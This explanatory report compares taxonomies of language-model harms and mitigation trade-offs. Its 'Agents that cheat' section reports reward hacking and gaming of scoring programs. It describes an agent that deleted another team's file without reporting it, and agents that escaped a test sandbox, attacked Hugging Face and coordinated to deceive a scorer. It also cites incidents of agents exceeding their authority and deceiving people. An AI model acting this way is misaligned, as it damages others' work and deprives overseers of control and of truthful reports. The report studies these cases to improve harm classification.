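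The two studies can both be right. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the three models in the cold comparison. Small models may forget more during fine-tuning. Even in Shi and colleagues' results, fine-tuning on warm replies lowered general knowledge scores by 4 points more than fine-tuning on unaltered ones in two of the three models, though it lowered them by less in the third.

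Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task, with warm replies for emotional support, direct ones for maths and firm ones for users who sought agreement. In Llama, this raised the share of answers that resisted sycophancy from 3.7% to only 9.6% and lowered the model's score on a programming test by 11 points.

### Measures that help several families

Some measures reduce several harms at once. Web data contain many copies of the same text, and a model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears on 100 pages than one that appears once, because it trains on that passage about 100 times as often. Removing the extra copies makes the model less likely to reproduce the passage. This reduces both information hazards, such as revealing someone's phone number, and intellectual property harms, such as reproducing a chapter of a novel.

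It also strengthens differential privacy when a developer applies the guarantee to single documents, because fewer documents then contain the same person's phone number.

Software that removes only exact duplicates will miss a repeated phone number if it is written in a different format. Removing duplicates might also increase misinformation, because deleting copies of a news article could leave some facts in the training text only once, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors about such facts.

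Improving answers in a neglected language has fewer drawbacks. If a chatbot answers questions about elections less accurately in Spanish than in English, improving the Spanish answers reduces both misinformation and discrimination.

### Choosing for the whole set of harms

Suppose a company wants to reduce misuse of its chatbot and can afford one of two measures. The first is a strict filter that blocks anything that looks suspicious. The second is a moderate filter that blocks less, combined with keeping records of requests and closing accounts that show a pattern of abuse. The figures are invented, and a minus sign means the measure causes additional harms.

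| Family | Harms prevented a year: strict filter | Harms prevented a year: moderate filter and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 50 | 40 |
| Discrimination | −15 | −4 |
| Information hazards | 0 | −6 |
| Misinformation | −10 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 30 |

The strict filter prevents more misuse than the moderate filter with monitoring. But it also wrongly blocks more questions from and about minorities, and some patients it turns away find worse advice elsewhere. Monitoring creates records that can leak. Overall, the moderate filter with monitoring prevents five more harms than the strict filter.

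The total treats all harms as equally bad. If each misuse harm is w times as bad as any other harm in the table, the strict filter is worth 50w − 25 and the moderate one 40w − 10, so the strict filter is better when w is above 1.5. A company worried about large cyberattacks might reasonably choose the strict filter, but one worried mostly about students cheating probably shouldn't.

### Checking for side effects

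Using seven families of harm seems to make a mitigation's side effects easier to find, because a team has a third as many effects to check as it would with DeepMind's 21 separate risks. This advantage depends on the team having a suitable test for each family and running it both with and without the mitigation.

One score per family isn't enough to show when reducing one harm increases another. The discrimination family includes both hate speech and poor performance in a dialect, so its score could improve while speakers of the dialect got worse answers. Averages across users can also obscure harm to a small group. If a mitigation raises the error rate by 20 percentage points for 5% of users and changes nothing for the rest, the overall rate rises by only one point.

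The tests also have to resemble real use. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and maths, but the gap in accuracy between them widened when users expressed sadness. A developer needs a comparison model with the same training but a neutral tone to find out whether warmth itself causes the loss of accuracy.

Checking for many side effects will also produce false alarms. If a team tests ten mitigations, each with no effect on the six families of harm it wasn't designed for, about three of the 60 comparisons will appear to show side effects by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold. The team should repeat any test with a surprising result before abandoning a useful mitigation.

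Some side effects of reducing harm don't fit any of the families. A patient who gets no answer and looks no further has not been misled, insulted or exposed, though a refusal that mostly affects Zulu speakers does count as discrimination. The team could detect the patient's problem only by counting the harmless requests the model refuses. It would have to look for effects on jobs after release.

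## Would another way of grouping harms work better?

Other groupings work better for some purposes. DeepMind's families mostly sort harms by how they arise, but a lawyer may care more about who caused the harm, a charity about who suffered, and a tester about what a test can measure. The child's overdose, in which a parent follows a chatbot's wrong advice about fever medicine, is a convenient case for comparing these groupings because most of them cover it.

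### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI risk repository* covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classifies them both by cause and by subject.

The team classified each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal (intentional) or not (unintentional), and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Coders could also answer "other" to each question. Of the 1,480 risks with enough detail, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, while 13% of risks arose before deployment and 62% after it. The percentages measure how often documents mention a kind of risk, not how often harm occurs, so a risk that ten documents mention counts ten times.

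Three options for each of three factors give 27 combinations, but very different harms can fall into the same one. The overdose and a story in which every nurse is a woman are both unintentional risks that an AI system causes after deployment, but better medical references would help only with the overdose.

To classify risks by subject, the team sorted as many as possible into DeepMind's six risk areas from 2022. When risks didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again, ending with seven domains and 24 subdomains.

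| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Leaks and inferences of private information; weaknesses in AI systems that attackers can exploit |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared view of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and targeted manipulation |
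| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human work; competition between developers; governance failure; environmental damage |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

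The repository's seventh domain is therefore AI system safety, not law. The repository lists imitation of creative work under the socioeconomic domain, as part of the devaluation of human work.

The 74 documents each cover between one and 20 of the 24 subdomains, with an average of eight. The risks that most often failed to fit DeepMind's areas concerned system safety, security weaknesses, competition between developers and governance. Those topics account for nine subdomains, which suggests that DeepMind's areas cover about 15. That is well above average, but the comparison favours DeepMind because the team built its subdomains by extending DeepMind's list.

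### Stages and victims

*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 200 studies and sorts harms into five groups by stage in a model's life: harms before deployment (such as badly paid data labelling), harms from direct output, misuse, harms to society, and harms from downstream applications (such as medical diagnosis).

Grouping harms by stage helps in deciding who is responsible, because the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the hospital that uses the product each control different decisions. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five groups in a review of who should answer for harm from language models.

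However, only the first of the five groups is strictly a stage. The other four can occur on the same day after release, and they differ in intent, scale or setting. The scheme also separates closely related harms. Private data appear in one group as training text, in another as output and in a third as the target of attacks, so a developer who wants to stop leaks has to look in all three.

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, start from the damage. They have nine types of harm:

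- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

The broader categories contain 69 more specific harms. The researchers drew on a collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, and wanted journalists, charities and the general public to be able to use the classification. An incident can have several labels, each marked as an actual or a potential harm.

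A parent can report a physical harm without knowing anything about language models. But the label "physical harm" is much less useful to a developer, since it covers both a wrong dose and instructions for a bomb. It's unclear how easily the public could apply the scheme. Members of the working group made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents while refining it, but they had not tested it with outsiders when they published it.

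### Policies, duties and tests

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* takes its categories from existing rules. The researchers read 16 company policies and eight government policies from the EU, the US and China line by line. They identified 314 kinds of risk and grouped them into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

Many of the 314 categories are combinations. The 60 categories of discrimination, for example, pair each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, including caste and pregnancy. Another 72 categories pair privacy violations with types of sensitive data. Together, these make up 42% of the list.

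A list like this helps a company compare the rules it faces in different countries. It can also reveal gaps, such as the disempowerment of workers, which a 2023 US executive order covered but none of the company policies did. But a rule's existence doesn't prove that it prevents harm. Some Chinese policies forbid "subverting state power", and the researchers regard pressure on companies to enforce such rules as censorship. Rules also change. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

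Regulators group risks by what organisations should do about them. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile for generative AI that lists 12 risks, including intellectual property and "confabulation", its word for hallucination. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers meet legal duties, lists four systemic risks in its safety chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A systemic risk, in the EU's sense, threatens something like public health or security and can spread rapidly (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*).

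Legal duties tend to cover fewer risks than policymakers discuss, partly because companies must be able to comply with them. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found 23 of its 45 third-level categories in EU legislation when it counted explanatory passages, but only seven in the AI Act's mandatory requirements.

Testers need categories they can measure. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazards, including hate, privacy and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine. Testers send a model prompts about each hazard and count the unsafe replies. The benchmark leaves out economic harm, which isn't visible in the replies.

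### What changes when the grouping changes

The table shows where each grouping would probably place the overdose.

| Grouping | Basis | Place of the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Seven families | How the harm arises | Misinformation; also human-computer interaction if the chatbot's manner won the parent's trust |
| *The AI risk repository*, causes | Who, intent and timing | AI system, unintentional, after deployment |
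| *The AI risk repository*, domains | Subject | Misinformation |
| Chen and colleagues | Stage | Direct output; downstream application if the product is for medical use |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Effect | Physical |
| *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | Policy text | Advice in heavily regulated industries |
| NIST profile | Risks for organisations to manage | Confabulation |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks | None of the four |
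| AILuminate | Hazards testable in replies | Specialised advice |

The grouping affects what people are likely to do next. Someone who files the case under misinformation will probably try to make the chatbot more accurate. Accuracy matters less under "advice in heavily regulated industries". OpenAI's policy, one of those behind that category, prohibited tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional, so even the correct dose could have broken the rule. The "physical" category directs attention to the child's injury, which a doctor or a court would need to assess.

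A single overdose does not clearly fit any category in the EU code because the code covers much larger dangers. But if the error that caused the overdose reached millions of parents, it could threaten public health.

The seven families and the repository's domains seem the most useful of these groupings for choosing a technical mitigation, because their categories come closest to describing the fault. They are less useful for deciding who should pay or for counting injuries.

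### Agents that cheat

The seven families are harder to apply to harm that an AI agent causes while carrying out a legitimate task. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, or finding a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

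Training can produce such behaviour without anyone wanting it. If honest work earns full marks in 60% of attempts and tampering with the scoring program earns them in 95%, training that rewards only the score will favour tampering.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's cheating rate as an average over 25 scenarios. The table combines these rates with other figures that Faisal reports.

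| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Cheating rates in everyday work could be quite different.

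None of the seven families fits the case of the deleted file well. The user had no malicious purpose, so it wasn't misuse. The missing report might count as a misleading omission, but a truthful report would not have restored the file. With Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy, an analyst could record a financial or business harm without deciding why the agent acted as it did. The repository's seventh domain explicitly includes reward hacking, in its category for AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. AILuminate would probably miss the case because it tests replies, and the damage here came from an action.

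Agents have also caused trouble outside their tests. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring program. A cyberattack normally counts as misuse, but here OpenAI had no criminal's account to close and needed to contain its own agents instead.

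Other evidence suggests that ordinary monitoring can still catch much of this behaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes 25 incidents in which agents both exceeded their authority and deceived people. In none of the collected incidents did agents take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them, but this depends on someone doing the monitoring.

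### Groups of agents and AI welfare

A group of agents can fail even when each agent follows its instructions. Suppose ten shops let agents set their prices, and each agent learns that its rivals match every price cut. All ten agents may settle on high prices without the owners agreeing to it. The high prices harm customers economically, but an inspector who studied one agent at a time would find nothing wrong.

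Errors can also accumulate. If ten agents work in sequence, each independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, and none corrects another's work, the chance of a correct final result is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Only 7% of the documents in *The AI risk repository* discuss multi-agent risks, perhaps because many of those documents predate companies' wide use of agents.

AI welfare is even rarer and appears in only two of the 74 documents. It concerns possible harm to AI systems themselves, if any of them can have experiences that matter morally. Including it in the seven families would require changing the definition of harm, which covers only people, groups and society. Adding a new family would not settle whether an AI system can be a victim. If it can, several existing mechanisms might apply, such as misuse when a user deliberately torments a chatbot.

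### A new family or a separate list

The case for an eighth family is that harm from agents exceeding their authority has a distinct cause and needs distinct remedies, such as limiting an agent's permissions, requiring a person to approve deletions, and monitoring what the agent does. A team that used the seven families as a checklist might not think of these measures. It might improve the agent's factual accuracy and screen out malicious users, but the agent could still delete a file without permission.

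One objection to the new family is that an agent can cause any type of damage, including a leaked address or a lost job. But human-computer interaction harms can also involve any type of damage, and they form a family because they arise through conversation. Deciding what the new family should contain is a more serious problem. The repository's seventh domain combines agents' goals with unreliability, lack of transparency and AI welfare. Lack of transparency is a hazard that can make any harm harder to prevent, and the overdose could count as a case of unreliability.

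A separate scheme could cover hazards in more detail. Gipiškis and colleagues have a chapter on agency that covers goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion. They describe their categories as a search aid, not a taxonomy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has headings such as uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Specialists need this detail because a test for self-replication has little in common with a test for deception.

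But separate lists could deepen an existing division among researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined about 3,500 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics has concentrated on injustice and existing harms, and AI safety on risks from advanced capabilities. They classed 95.4% of the papers as not engaging with the other field. A language model did the classifying, and many papers on narrow topics may have had no reason to discuss the other field. Still, a company that gave one list to its ethics team and the other to its safety team could easily overlook an agent that discriminates to meet a hiring target.

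On balance, adding a narrow eighth family seems better than keeping agents on a separate list. It would cover harm from an AI system's action that goes beyond what the people in charge permitted. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. The new family would include the deleted file and the attack on Hugging Face. It would leave out the ten pricing agents, whose effect on customers already belongs to the socioeconomic family. Specialists could keep their detailed lists of hazards within the new family.

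### Few categories or many

A team can remember seven or eight families and go through them in a meeting, but nobody is likely to do that with 314 categories. Longer lists also cost more to test. Suppose a tester wants to estimate how often a model fails in each category, to within 5 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. The number of independent prompts needed for each category is at most

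n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

Seven categories would therefore need about 2,700 prompts, and 314 would need about 120,000. Real incidents are even scarcer. Li and colleagues' collection has 499, which would average 71 for each of seven families but fewer than two for each of 314 categories.

Broad categories, on the other hand, can hide serious failures. If a family contains ten equally tested risks, and a model fails 40% of the time on one and 1% of the time on the others, its average failure rate is only 4.9%. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* similarly argues that two companies' policies may both ban harassment but forbid different things. It divides harassment into 11 specific risks and finds that no company's policy covered more than six.

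More categories don't guarantee more precise labels, though. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents into 14 categories, twice as many as the seven families, and allows several labels for each report. A language model assigned the labels, and nobody verified the events. "Hidden backdoors" applies to 0.4% of the reports, while "other misalignment", which gives little information about what went wrong, applies to 43.1%.

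With a hierarchy, a team doesn't have to choose one level of detail for every purpose. It can use the families to decide where to look, then divide only those that matter for its product. A category is worth splitting when its members need different mitigations, tests or thresholds. Misuse should be split because weapons and school essays need very different thresholds. Discrimination by caste and by pregnancy may need separate test questions, but an employer could use the same procedure to audit its hiring tool for both.
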